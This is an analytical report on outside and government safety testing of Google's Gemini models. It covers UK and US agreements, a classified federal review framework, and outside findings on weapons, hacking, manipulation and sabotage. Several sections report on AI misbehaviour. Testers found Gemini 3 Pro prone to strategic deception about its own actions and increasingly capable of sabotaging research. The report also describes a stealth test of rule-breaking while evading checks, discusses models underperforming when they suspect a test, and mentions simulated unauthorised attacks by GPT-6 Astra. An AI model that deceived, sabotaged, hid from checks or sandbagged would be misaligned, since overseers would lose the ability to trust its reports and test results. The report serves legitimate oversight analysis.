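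The same ties could make the institute's researchers reluctant to publish embarrassing results about Google, a company they write papers with, used to work for, or might join later. When Fortune asked whether the new partnership would affect the institute's objectivity, Isaac did not answer directly. He called the partnership "a separate kind of relationship" from the two sides' other dealings, and said no money would change hands and the researchers would publish their work for anyone to check.

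Those assurances help with the joint research, which outsiders will be able to read, but not much with the testing, because the institute has not published a dedicated post on its Gemini results. The larger conflict of interest may be in the science and technology department, which the institute belongs to. That department is exploring a "Gemini for Government" service and a version of Gemini for English schools, and Google had promised £5 billion of investment in Britain earlier in 2025. The memorandum's conflict-of-interest clause covers only future procurement, not safety tests.

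The institute's record with other companies is fairly reassuring. It works closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, yet in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models. It is harder to judge whether the institute would be as frank about Google, because there is no comparable Gemini result. The memorandum also leaves open whether staff who work on joint papers with Google may test its models. A rule separating the two jobs would remove one of the simpler reasons for doubt.

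## How did the US government come to test Gemini?

Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to let US officials test its models before release, about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed similar agreements. The Trump administration has since added a confidential review for models with strong hacking skills and a one-page safety accord with the largest AI companies. Neither Google nor the government has published the May agreement or any results of testing Gemini under it.

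### OpenAI and Anthropic signed first

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the institute announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Google did not sign an agreement that month, and neither Google nor the institute seems to have publicly explained why.

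Google did not seem to object to government testing itself, since it had apparently given the British institute early access to Gemini Ultra that February. Google may have been negotiating more slowly than its rivals, or may have disliked the terms. The American institute was also less than a year old and may have wanted to start with two companies. These explanations are guesses. The Seoul text did not require Google to sign a testing agreement, so Google did not break a promise by not signing one.

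The absence also does not show that US officials did not test Gemini before 2026. They could have tested any public Gemini model as ordinary customers, and Google could have given them private access to an unreleased one. When Google defended its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro in August 2025, it named no American agency among its testers. This is weak evidence against private access, because Google would probably have cited an American test to support its case unless it had promised to keep the test confidential. It is not enough to conclude that no test took place, so this report treats American testing of Gemini in those months as not disclosed.

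### The institute becomes CAISI

The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety" from its name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine says CAISI's tests aim to find national security risks, with a focus on hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons.

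The institute's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 had already covered hacking, so the new emphasis was a smaller change than the new name suggests. But with its brief limited to national security, no federal body tests for some other subjects, such as radicalisation and damage to democracy.

CAISI also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST has not described the changes.

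When Google joined, the organisation's director, Chris Fall, had only recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios.

### What Google DeepMind agreed to

NIST announced the agreement on 5 May 2026, together with agreements with Microsoft and xAI. The agreement covers tests before and after release, and related research with the companies. Officials from across the government may take part in the tests. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

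The provision for classified testing matters because officials checking whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon may need to ask about secret information. Sending those questions through Google's ordinary API would put state secrets on a company's servers. Officials could ask them in a classified setting, but NIST did not describe how Google would get a model into one.

Some developers give CAISI models with their safeguards removed. If Google is one of them, CAISI has better access to Gemini than the private groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro without a helpful-only version.

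NIST's figure of more than 40 completed evaluations may include tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", because it comes directly after a sentence about all three. Some of the evaluations covered leading models that were still unreleased, which is good evidence that CAISI tests models early. But Google's agreement was new when NIST gave the figure, so probably few of the evaluations involved an unreleased Gemini model.

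NIST announced that tests before release would happen but did not publish the agreement that provides for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which Gemini models the agreement covers, how long officials get with each one, whether Google has to wait for their findings or whether CAISI may publish them. The British memorandum is public but does not promise tests before release.

Weeks later, in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while officials put a new executive order into effect. Gizmodo, relaying the story, described a background of growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to two senior White House officials about the reported pause. His office released the letter with a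 statement (2026) in which he argued that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI "will only become more critical".

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed that executive order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives. The draft would have asked companies to give the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order cut this to 30, Tom's Hardware reported.

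The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave officials 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a company could:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered;
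- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are covered. The text does not name CAISI, whose parent body, NIST, has only a consulting role. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the new assessments to build on CAISI's existing ones.

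The order's tests also cover only hacking. A Gemini model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful with biological viruses could fall below the threshold. Federal testing for that danger would still depend on the May 2026 agreement.

In the same section, Trump specified that the order does not authorise a licence or any other compulsory approval before release. Yet the government held back two companies' models that month. The Commerce Department had already forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners and were clearing access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement becoming the norm. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) blamed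 contradictory impulses within the administration and the "gutting of agencies".

These cases probably made voluntary testing more attractive to Google. A company that gives officials early access to a model may learn of their objections before launch, when addressing them would be far less expensive than being ordered to withdraw the model afterward.

The clearest report of US officials getting a Gemini model early concerns Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small model that Google trained further to find and fix security flaws. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google said on 21 July it had made the model available to the government before release. Google's own announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026), made the weaker claim that governments and trusted partners would "soon" get exclusive access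 through CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code. A government agency could use the model to repair its software without ever checking what the model could do for an attacker. These two accounts are therefore evidence of early access but not of testing, though Google may have said more elsewhere.

### A framework the public cannot read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline, but it would not disclose the contents. The tests and the threshold are classified, though the framework itself is not (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

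Google had more influence over the framework than most companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported that Google and others had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both reports could be true if the final text differed from the draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists Google among the companies at that meeting and reports that those present agreed to the arrangement.

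The framework's contents are known only through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they say it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Gemini models are closed, so the strongest would presumably qualify.

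Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which means they would test something close to what the public gets. But testing a nearly finished model leaves little time for repairs. If officials found a serious problem in the fourth week, Google would have to choose between postponing a planned launch and releasing the model with a known fault.

During the review, companies would keep the model in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If that is right, the framework would cover a company's use of its own unreleased models, which most testing schemes ignore. It would also burden Google, whose engineers were using Gemini 4 Argon internally before its launch. But the word could also refer to government employees,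 and there is no way to tell without the framework's text.

A coalition from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework's text, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the White House's cyber office withheld all 30 of its records on the framework, partly on national security grounds, according to Reed (2026), in *White House withholds AI testing framework records*.

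### Did the review delay Gemini 4?

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Reuters described the model as late in *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), and Mills (2026) wrote of a long gap at the top of Google's range in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Google said it was taking part in the voluntary federal process, so the government may have delayed the model.

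The review is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays, because it lasts at most 30 days and the delays lasted months. The framework was also finished only in August, so it can't explain a delay that began in the spring or early summer. Google might have waited for the rules to settle before setting a launch date, or officials might have asked for changes during the review. Either would have added some weeks, but there is no clear evidence of either.

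The framework is also an unlikely cause of the 13-day gap between Argon's limited release and its public launch. The government's window closes when a model goes to trusted partners, and the security professionals who got Argon on 30 September were such partners. Google's explanation was that it was still adjusting the safeguards.

### The accord of September 2026

The day before announcing Argon, Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that courts will not enforce it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

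The accord promises independent audits, not external pre-deployment testing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes its promise to work with "independent auditors", who will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. Such auditors check a system and the controls around it against the company's intentions, whereas capability testers look for the worst that a model could do in the wrong hands, whatever the company intended.

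Google needs both auditors and capability testers, because they check for different things. Google gave vetted defenders a version of Argon without its hacking safeguards. If a defender asks that version to break into a practice network and it succeeds, an auditor has nothing to report, because Google built it to do this. A capability tester would record how far the model got, how much less skill the attacker needed and whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. An auditor could find problems that a tester would miss, such as a monitoring system that staff had switched off or warnings that nobody read.

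Basu's phrase "outside evaluators" could include people who test models. But neither Basu nor The Straits Times reports any requirement to have models tested before release, and a yearly audit of models already on sale would seem to satisfy the wording they quote.

Trump said he was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, and the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". No federal law now requires a company to let outsiders test a model before release. The FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of the strongest models under a civilian-led federal framework, was still a bill when Nolan described it in August.

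### How much secrecy is justified?

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. Questions based on classified weapons research have to stay classified, and publishing detailed results can be dangerous. If CAISI reported that one model was much better than its rivals at a difficult step in growing a pathogen, attackers would know which model to use.

Secrecy may also make companies more candid. Google gives officials its valuable models, perhaps without safeguards, though no law requires it to. It would be less willing to do so if rivals could soon read about the models' weaknesses. The executive order therefore provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure when the government has a company's model.

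The candour argument is weaker than it looks, though. American and British officials published results from their tests of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and publishing at that level of detail evidently did not drive the company away, since it went on working with CAISI.

Neither argument applies to the framework itself, because the government's definition of a covered model contains no company's trade secrets and knowing how many days a review lasts wouldn't help an attacker. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also objected, saying the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Smaller companies have a commercial complaint as well, because they would have to decide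 whether to take part without having read the rules, which Google helped to shape.

Secret results also create a problem for people who rely on Gemini. Google can truthfully say that it takes part in the federal process, and many customers will hear this as official approval. They can't find out whether officials tested the model they are using, or whether the findings worried those officials. CAISI could list the models it has tested, with the dates and whether the safeguards were on, without revealing anything sensitive. Findings are harder to publish, and it seems reasonable to let officials withhold details until Google has fixed any problems they found.

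## What outside testing did Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 receive?

Neither the British nor the American government seems to have published results from testing a Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 model, so most of what the public knows comes from Google. Google's account is most detailed for Gemini 3 Pro, which it launched as a preview on 18 November 2025. The safety report on that model gives outside testers' findings on each severe danger next to Google's own, so readers can compare them.

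### Who tested Gemini 3 Pro, and when

In the report, Google DeepMind wrote that it chose independent specialist groups for their subject knowledge and experience testing models, and that the groups used their own methods. It did not name the groups and mostly called them "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether one or several tested for each danger.

Google did not name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as testers of Gemini 3 until 23 days after the launch, in its December post on the UK partnership, and it did not say there which firm produced which findings (Google DeepMind, 2025). Apollo Research seems the most likely to have run the tests of deception, but this is a guess. Google added "and more" after the three names, so there may have been other testers, possibly including governments.

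A comment on the AI newsletter thezvi, apparently by a reader, credited Google with publishing safety results along with the model this time, but found it "disappointing how little we know about external testing" and argued that named testers could confirm the basic facts in Google's account. That is a good argument, because Google alone wrote the summaries, and if it had toned down a finding, journalists would not have known whom to ask. A firm that studies biological weapons may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but that can't explain why Google left out three firms in November and named them in December.

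Google did not say when the outside tests took place. It said the findings "informed" its decision that the model had not reached a critical capability level, and it relied on that decision when it judged the model acceptable to release. If this account is right, the testers reported at least some findings before the launch. This is stronger evidence of pre-deployment testing than Google gave for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose outside testers mainly worked on a version that came after the first public release.

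The testers had a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, not the released version. Google said its own tests found no "material capability change" in the final version. This is fairly convincing for skills such as writing attack software, but less so for behaviour, because a developer can change how readily a model refuses or deceives without changing its scores in coding or biology. Google ran some extra weapons tests on the final version as a precaution, but its section on deception described no similar check.

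### Weapons

The outside testers played out attack scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons. They found that the model might save time for people with technical training. For people with less training, it had "minimal and sometimes negative utility" because its answers lacked detail and added little to public sources. Negative utility means these people could do worse with the model than without it, presumably by following vague or mistaken advice.

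Google's critical level for weapons concerns attackers with low to medium resources, who may still be well trained. A trained chemist working alone in a rented garage has few resources, and the model might save this kind of person time. The outside finding is therefore less reassuring than it first looks, though saving someone time is still far from making an attack possible. Google's own specialists similarly found that the benefits were mostly time savings from pulling public information together.

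Outside testers ran a separate series of evaluations covering radiological and nuclear weapons and judged that the model had "moderate malign misuse potential", the second of four levels on their scale (minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic). They concluded that its answers were not complete or actionable enough to help an attacker significantly.

Google called this consistent with its internal results, and the two sets of testers did reach the same conclusion, but for somewhat different reasons. Google's own experts found the model's nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but discounted them because they contained little that was not already on the web. The outside testers put more weight on the answers being hard to act on, though they may have been averaging in radiological questions, which would explain the difference. It matters which reason is correct. If the answers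 are hard to use, a later model could become dangerous by giving better ones. If they are usable but not new, the danger depends on how much an attacker gains from having scattered public facts in one place.

Google also drew on a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, an outside group, in which novices attempted biological laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. This came closer to a real attack than a written test does, since a person can have good instructions and still lack the practical skill to follow them. Google names Panoplia in the report, unlike the groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro. But the trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, so it was not pre-deployment testing of either model. The results were preliminary, and Google gave no figures.

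The trial's results also apply only partly to the newer model. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than its predecessors on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, especially on those about cloning DNA. It showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The trial was also not fully independent, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, coordinated it and paid part of the cost.

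### Hacking

Outside testers gave the model realistic tasks based loosely on standard lists of the stages of a cyberattack. It was faster than people at some of them, including using well-defined tools and basic reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). It struggled more with harder tasks.

The comparison with people was useful because Google's own tests did not include one. The statement about hard and easy tasks gives very little information, since almost any test-taker does better on easy tasks. Google published no scores from the outside testers, so readers can't tell at what point the tasks became difficult.

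In the company's own testing, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges on the benchmark Google used for earlier models, against six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. The model solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved them properly. These results took the model past the alert threshold for hacking.

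Google and an unnamed outside company had meanwhile built 13 harder challenges, each requiring a complete attack from reconnaissance to break-in. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish, so Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. The outside testers' finding therefore supports Google's conclusion only if their "hard" tasks resembled the new challenges. If they resembled the old ones, the testers found the model weaker than Google did, perhaps because they spent less effort on elicitation.

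### Manipulation

Google and the outside testers tested different things here. A model reaches Google's critical level if it can change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm. To test for this, Google recruited 610 people online. Some talked with a chatbot about an issue, while others read cards with common arguments for and against. Google compared how far each group's opinions shifted and how willing its members were to donate or sign a petition. On most measures Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards, but not significantly more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

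The outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and damage to democracy. Their own classifier, which subject experts had checked, found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Google did not give the rate, but even one in a thousand would mean about 75 harmful answers.

These results show that the model usually did not produce extremist material when asked. They do not show whether its arguments change minds, because the outside test did not have people read them. Google fairly called the outside work a "useful complement" to its own, but nobody outside Google is on record as having checked its conclusion about the critical level for manipulation.

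### Sabotage and deception

Outside testers also examined whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research while working inside Google, because a model helping to build its successor could secretly damage the work. The testers found it better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but it could not succeed consistently at tasks with many steps. They thought it unlikely that the model could cause a catastrophe this way without human help, and Google's specialists agreed.

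Few of the outside tests looked at dangers that arise before a model's public release. Google's main internal test in this area measured how well a model does research, using five of the seven research engineering tasks in a benchmark. Outside testers measured a model's ability to sabotage research, which Google would have known much less about without them.

The most serious outside finding was that the model showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Testers put it in situations where it could gain something through deception or sabotage, and checked whether it would deceive a user or developer about its own actions.

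Google's specialists accepted that users might occasionally encounter such behaviour when the model works as an agent. They judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. They based this on Google's own tests, in which the model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness. In one stealth challenge, the model plays a customer support agent who can work faster by breaking rules but must avoid occasional checks.

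This reply is weakened by the possibility that a model inclined to deceive could score low on purpose in a test of deceptive skill. Google had some evidence against this. It found the model's written reasoning comprehensible in 99.98% of the transcripts it examined, and informative about the answer in 99.85%, so a plan to fail on purpose would probably have shown up. However, those figures describe ordinary transcripts, and the outside testers had found a problem that appears only in unusual circumstances.

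Google's reply is probably right for Gemini 3 Pro, which did poorly on several of these challenges, but it would be much weaker for a more capable model with the same tendency.

### How much does agreement prove?

Google reported that the outside results on weapons, hacking and research sabotage were consistent with its own. Agreement between two teams using different methods supports their findings, especially when neither has seen the other's work. But Google made the comparison itself and published little that would let a reader repeat it. It also used "consistent" for nuclear and hacking results that agreed only in their broadest conclusion.

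Google wrote that the outside evaluations had "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach" to assessing and reducing risk. Such tests cannot establish that. For example, a test of whether a model can plan a chemical attack does not show whether Google set its danger thresholds correctly.

Google had just changed the thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached its alert threshold for weapons in August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the revised one in November. Google said its September framework was better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be true, since knowing facts about pathogens is different from being able to use them. Outsiders tested the model, but Google set the threshold for judging the results and did not mention any outside review of it when explaining the change.

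### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview in February 2026. In July, Google DeepMind's public safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders may still have tested 3.1 Pro, since Google also summarises its evaluations in model cards and could have given them access without issuing a separate report.

Google might also have decided that 3.1 Pro did not need a full assessment, because its rules called for one on a later version only if that version was meaningfully more capable. The rule's weakness is that Google runs the tests used to decide whether a model has changed enough, so outsiders may never have a chance to find a change that Google missed.

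### Gemini 4 Argon

Google moved to a much longer kind of document with Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has a general section on outside testing, plus separate ones for weapons, hacking and manipulation. Each of these sections takes up about a page, while Google's assessment of Argon against the critical level for manipulation takes up about 11.

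Page counts are a poor guide to how much testing took place, and the headings do not give the testers' names, access or findings. The headings do separate independent testing from Google's other dealings with outsiders, which are covered under "Working with Other Third Parties". That distinction was less clear in Google's account of Gemini 3 Pro, where one unnamed company helped write Google's own hacking challenges and other groups tested the model independently.

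Google followed its section on outside weapons testing with one on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". A model that recognised a test could deliberately underperform, which would undermine both Google's results and those of outside testers. The addition is sensible because Google had relied on Gemini 3 Pro's low stealth scores to play down a finding of deception.

Judging by the headings, outside testing may also have narrowed in one area. Outsiders tested Gemini 3 Pro for research sabotage and deception. For Argon, Google's sections on loss of control and the automation of AI research have no separate heading for independent testing. Google reports its own findings there, including that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and that some parts of the work "are getting automated". The missing heading is only weak evidence of narrowing, because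 outsiders may have contributed to these sections or to the alignment assessment that follows them. Independent testing of these risks becomes more important with each generation, since Google's staff were already using Argon in their own work before its launch.

### What "cannot rule out" means

When Google assesses a model against a critical level, it can conclude that the model has reached the level, that it has not, or that Google "cannot rule out" that it has. The third conclusion is a deliberate safety margin for cases where Google's tests and its modeling of possible attacks leave too much doubt. Google then adds protections as though the model might be dangerous.

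Google first found that it could not rule out a dangerous ability when it assessed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think against its weapons level. After more analysis, it decided the model had not reached that level, so the finding can simply reflect unfinished work. It still has a large practical effect, because a model that lacks a dangerous ability stays safe even if someone breaks its filters. Once Google can't rule out the ability, the public depends on the filters.

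This would matter a great deal for a model such as Argon in both biology and hacking. In biology, outside testers could reduce the doubt with long tests by specialists or with laboratory trials like Panoplia's. Google could relax some restrictions that hinder legitimate scientists if the testers found that the model gave novices no real help, and it would have stronger grounds to tighten them or delay a release if they found substantial help. The doubt about hacking is more pressing because vetted defenders got a version of Argon without its hacking safeguards.

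An outside tester's disagreement with Google would be more valuable than its agreement, particularly where Google has concluded that a model is below a critical level. Google has little commercial reason to overstate the dangers of its own model, and some reason to understate them. The Argon report's headings do not show whether its outside testers agreed with Google on weapons or hacking. The headings on safeguards do not mention independent testing either, although press coverage of Argon's launch reported that external red teams had attacked the safeguards.

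### Carbon and Neon

When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, it said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. This is reasonable evidence that federal testers got access, but it does not show which agency tested Carbon, for how long, or whether the testing had finished.

Google published several security results for Carbon. With its guardrails off, the model scored about 88% on the security benchmark SEC-bench Pro. It scored 71% on CWE-bench and about 55% on ExploitGym. No attack succeeded against it on a benchmark of hidden malicious instructions built by the security firm Gray Swan. TrustList points out that these were Google's own evaluations. Using a test that someone else wrote makes scores easier to compare, but it isn't outside testing, because Google still decided how to run the model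 and how hard to push it.

Artificial Analysis, an outside firm, measured Carbon before the public could use it. It had its ranking ready on the day of the announcement, before it listed any public API for the model. If deployment means public access, this was external pre-deployment testing, but not the kind Google's safety promises are about, because a ranking of general ability does not test for severe dangers or weak safeguards. The early ranking shows that Google can arrange early access for an outside firm when it wants a result ready for launch day.

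Neon followed on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) called it Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Google sells Neon as its mid-range model, below Carbon, but Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point above Carbon, and cost about 17% less per task. Under Google's 2025 rule of sending its most capable models to outside testers, there is a strong case for testing Neon separately. The lower price also affects safety, because an attacker who needs many attempts can afford more of them.

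TrustList records Neon's price, availability and rankings but no outside safety testing, and Google does not seem to have named any safety testers for it. This supports at most a finding of "not disclosed". Google may have judged that its assessment of Argon or Carbon also covered Neon, which the framework would allow for versions that share most of their training.

The pace of these releases makes outside testing harder. Google's earlier testers had "a number of weeks" with a model. The federal process allows up to 30 days. A 30-day review of Carbon would have had to start by 28 September, two days before Google announced Argon, and a 30-day review of Neon would have had to start before Google announced Carbon. Testers could work on several models at once or shorten their reviews, but a small specialist firm may not have enough virologists or hackers to do either well.

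### Did an outside result change a release?

There is no public evidence that an outside test result delayed, blocked or altered the release of a Gemini 3 or Gemini 4 model. The table lists what Google disclosed about outside testing of each model. "None known" means no disclosure is known, though testing may have taken place.

| Release | Date | Named testers | Named governments | Areas tested by outsiders | Outside findings published |
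|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 (preview) | None in the safety report for tests of this model; Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode for "Gemini 3" in December | None tied to this model | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, research sabotage, deception | A short summary for each area, with almost no scores |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 (preview) | None known | None known | Not disclosed on Google's safety page | No separate safety report listed by July 2026 |
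| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (defenders), 13 October (public) | None in the report's headings | United States, through the voluntary process | Weapons, hacking, manipulation | A section on each area |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 (defenders), 10 November (wider) | None known for safety | United States, through the voluntary process | Not disclosed | None known |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | None known | None known | Not disclosed | None known |

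The deception finding for Gemini 3 Pro was perhaps the most likely to prompt a change. Google judged that the behaviour could affect users but was very unlikely to cause severe harm, and released the model. It did not describe a specific fix, but it called the outside results a baseline for measuring improvement as it added further protections, so it may have acted on them later.

Google did not say that an independent tester had asked for Argon's staged launch, though outside testing may have influenced it. The months of delays before the announcement could also have other explanations. Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), mentioned the delays alongside a leadership shake-up at DeepMind.

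Outside testing could still have influenced these models without leaving a public record. For example, a tester might report a jailbreak and Google might block it within days, without either of them disclosing it. If this happens, Google could show it without revealing anything dangerous by publishing how many outside findings led to a change before launch and what kind of change each one was.

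## On what terms do outside testers work?

Google sets the terms on which outsiders test Gemini, and those terms limit what the testers can find. It has disclosed the most about Gemini 2.5 Pro, in its June 2025 technical report and its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, and much less about Gemini 3 and 4. The British institute and CAISI have not published their terms for testing Gemini, so most of the evidence concerns private groups.

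### Time

The longest uninterrupted access Google reported in the survey was more than three weeks and no more than five. Google counted this as access before deployment, but the groups mainly tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the public could already use, so Google probably meant before the stable release.

Calendar weeks also overstate how long some groups worked, since not all of them tested full-time. A team that works two days a week for five weeks has ten working days to learn how the model behaves, build tools, run the tests, grade the answers and write a report. The UK institute's staff once spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools for a single model.

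### How often a short test misses a real ability

Even a well-prepared tester can miss an ability through bad luck. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of tries, the chance that it fails all n tries is (1 − p)^n. If it succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time, the chance that a tester misses the ability is 0.9^10, about 35%, with ten tries and 0.9^50, about 0.5%, with fifty.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 tries | In 50 tries | In 200 tries |
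|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |

The UK institute usually runs each task ten times, but it uses many related tasks, so a few unlucky failures need not distort its overall results. Google ran each of its 11 challenges on situational awareness, a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own setting, 50 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded at eight of the 11. At 95% confidence, 50 straight failures rule out a true success rate above about 6%, while ten rule out only rates above about 26%.

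Whether a 1% success rate is dangerous depends on the task. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack worked, and can have the model retry hundreds of times. Someone growing a virus may lose weeks on each bad set of instructions, so a rare success is much less useful.

More tries take time and money. If a tester has 40 hacking tasks, and each try takes two hours and $20 of computing, ten tries per task would take 800 hours and $8,000, while fifty would take 4,000 hours and $40,000. If the tester can run ten tries at once, the smaller plan would take just over three days and the larger one almost 17. With three weeks of access, the tester could finish the larger plan only by starting almost immediately, and would have no time to repeat it after improving its tools or receiving a new checkpoint.

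Limits on use therefore matter as much as the length of the testing period. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google set limits separately for each testing partner and made them higher than those for the public or business customers, but it still capped how many requests testers could send per minute or how much text they could process per day. In the example, a cap that allowed fifty tries at once would shorten the 17 days to a little over three. A company can partly make up for a short testing period by raising these caps.

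The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. If the tester's instructions are poor, the model may fail fifty times for the same reason. Google has not disclosed whether it shared its own test software with outside testers, which would have helped them avoid this problem.

### Which version, and with which safeguards

Google's outside testers have usually had a slightly earlier version of the model than the one eventually released to the public. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google also responded to outside findings partly with tests of an older version. The outside group tested the May preview for scheming, but Google's own published deception results, which it cited as further evidence that the risk of severe harm was low, came from the March preview. The two versions were probably similar, but readers can't verify that.

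The testers of Gemini 1.0 worked mostly with the safety filters on. The invited experts who tested the 2.5 Pro preview could turn the filters down or off in AI Studio, but only as far as ordinary users could. Their advantages over those users were higher limits, payment and contact with Google's specialists.

Refusals increase the number of tries a tester needs to detect an ability. Suppose a model would succeed at a task in 10% of tries but, even with the filters off, refuses four times out of five. The tester then sees success in only 2% of tries, and the chance of missing the ability in fifty tries rises from 0.5% to 36%. An attacker who later finds a reliable jailbreak gets the full 10%. The groups that tested 2.5 Pro had no helpful-only version to avoid this problem, and those that tested 1.5 Pro could not train the refusals away.

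The European Union's code sets a higher standard. Companies that sign it should give outside evaluators the model version with the fewest safety measures, and enough time, computing power and engineering support to test it. They should also share information such as past test results and relevant training data. Google made its experts available to learn about the outside groups' methods, but it did not say how much those experts told the groups in return.

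### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model suspects it is being tested rather than used. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that deliberately underperforms will look less capable than it is.

A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly affect their results. Suppose a model deceives its user in 10% of realistic situations but behaves well whenever it suspects a test, which it does in nine out of ten trials. A tester will see deception in only 1% of trials on average, and will have a 61% chance of seeing none in fifty. If the model suspects a test every time, running more trials will not reveal the deception.

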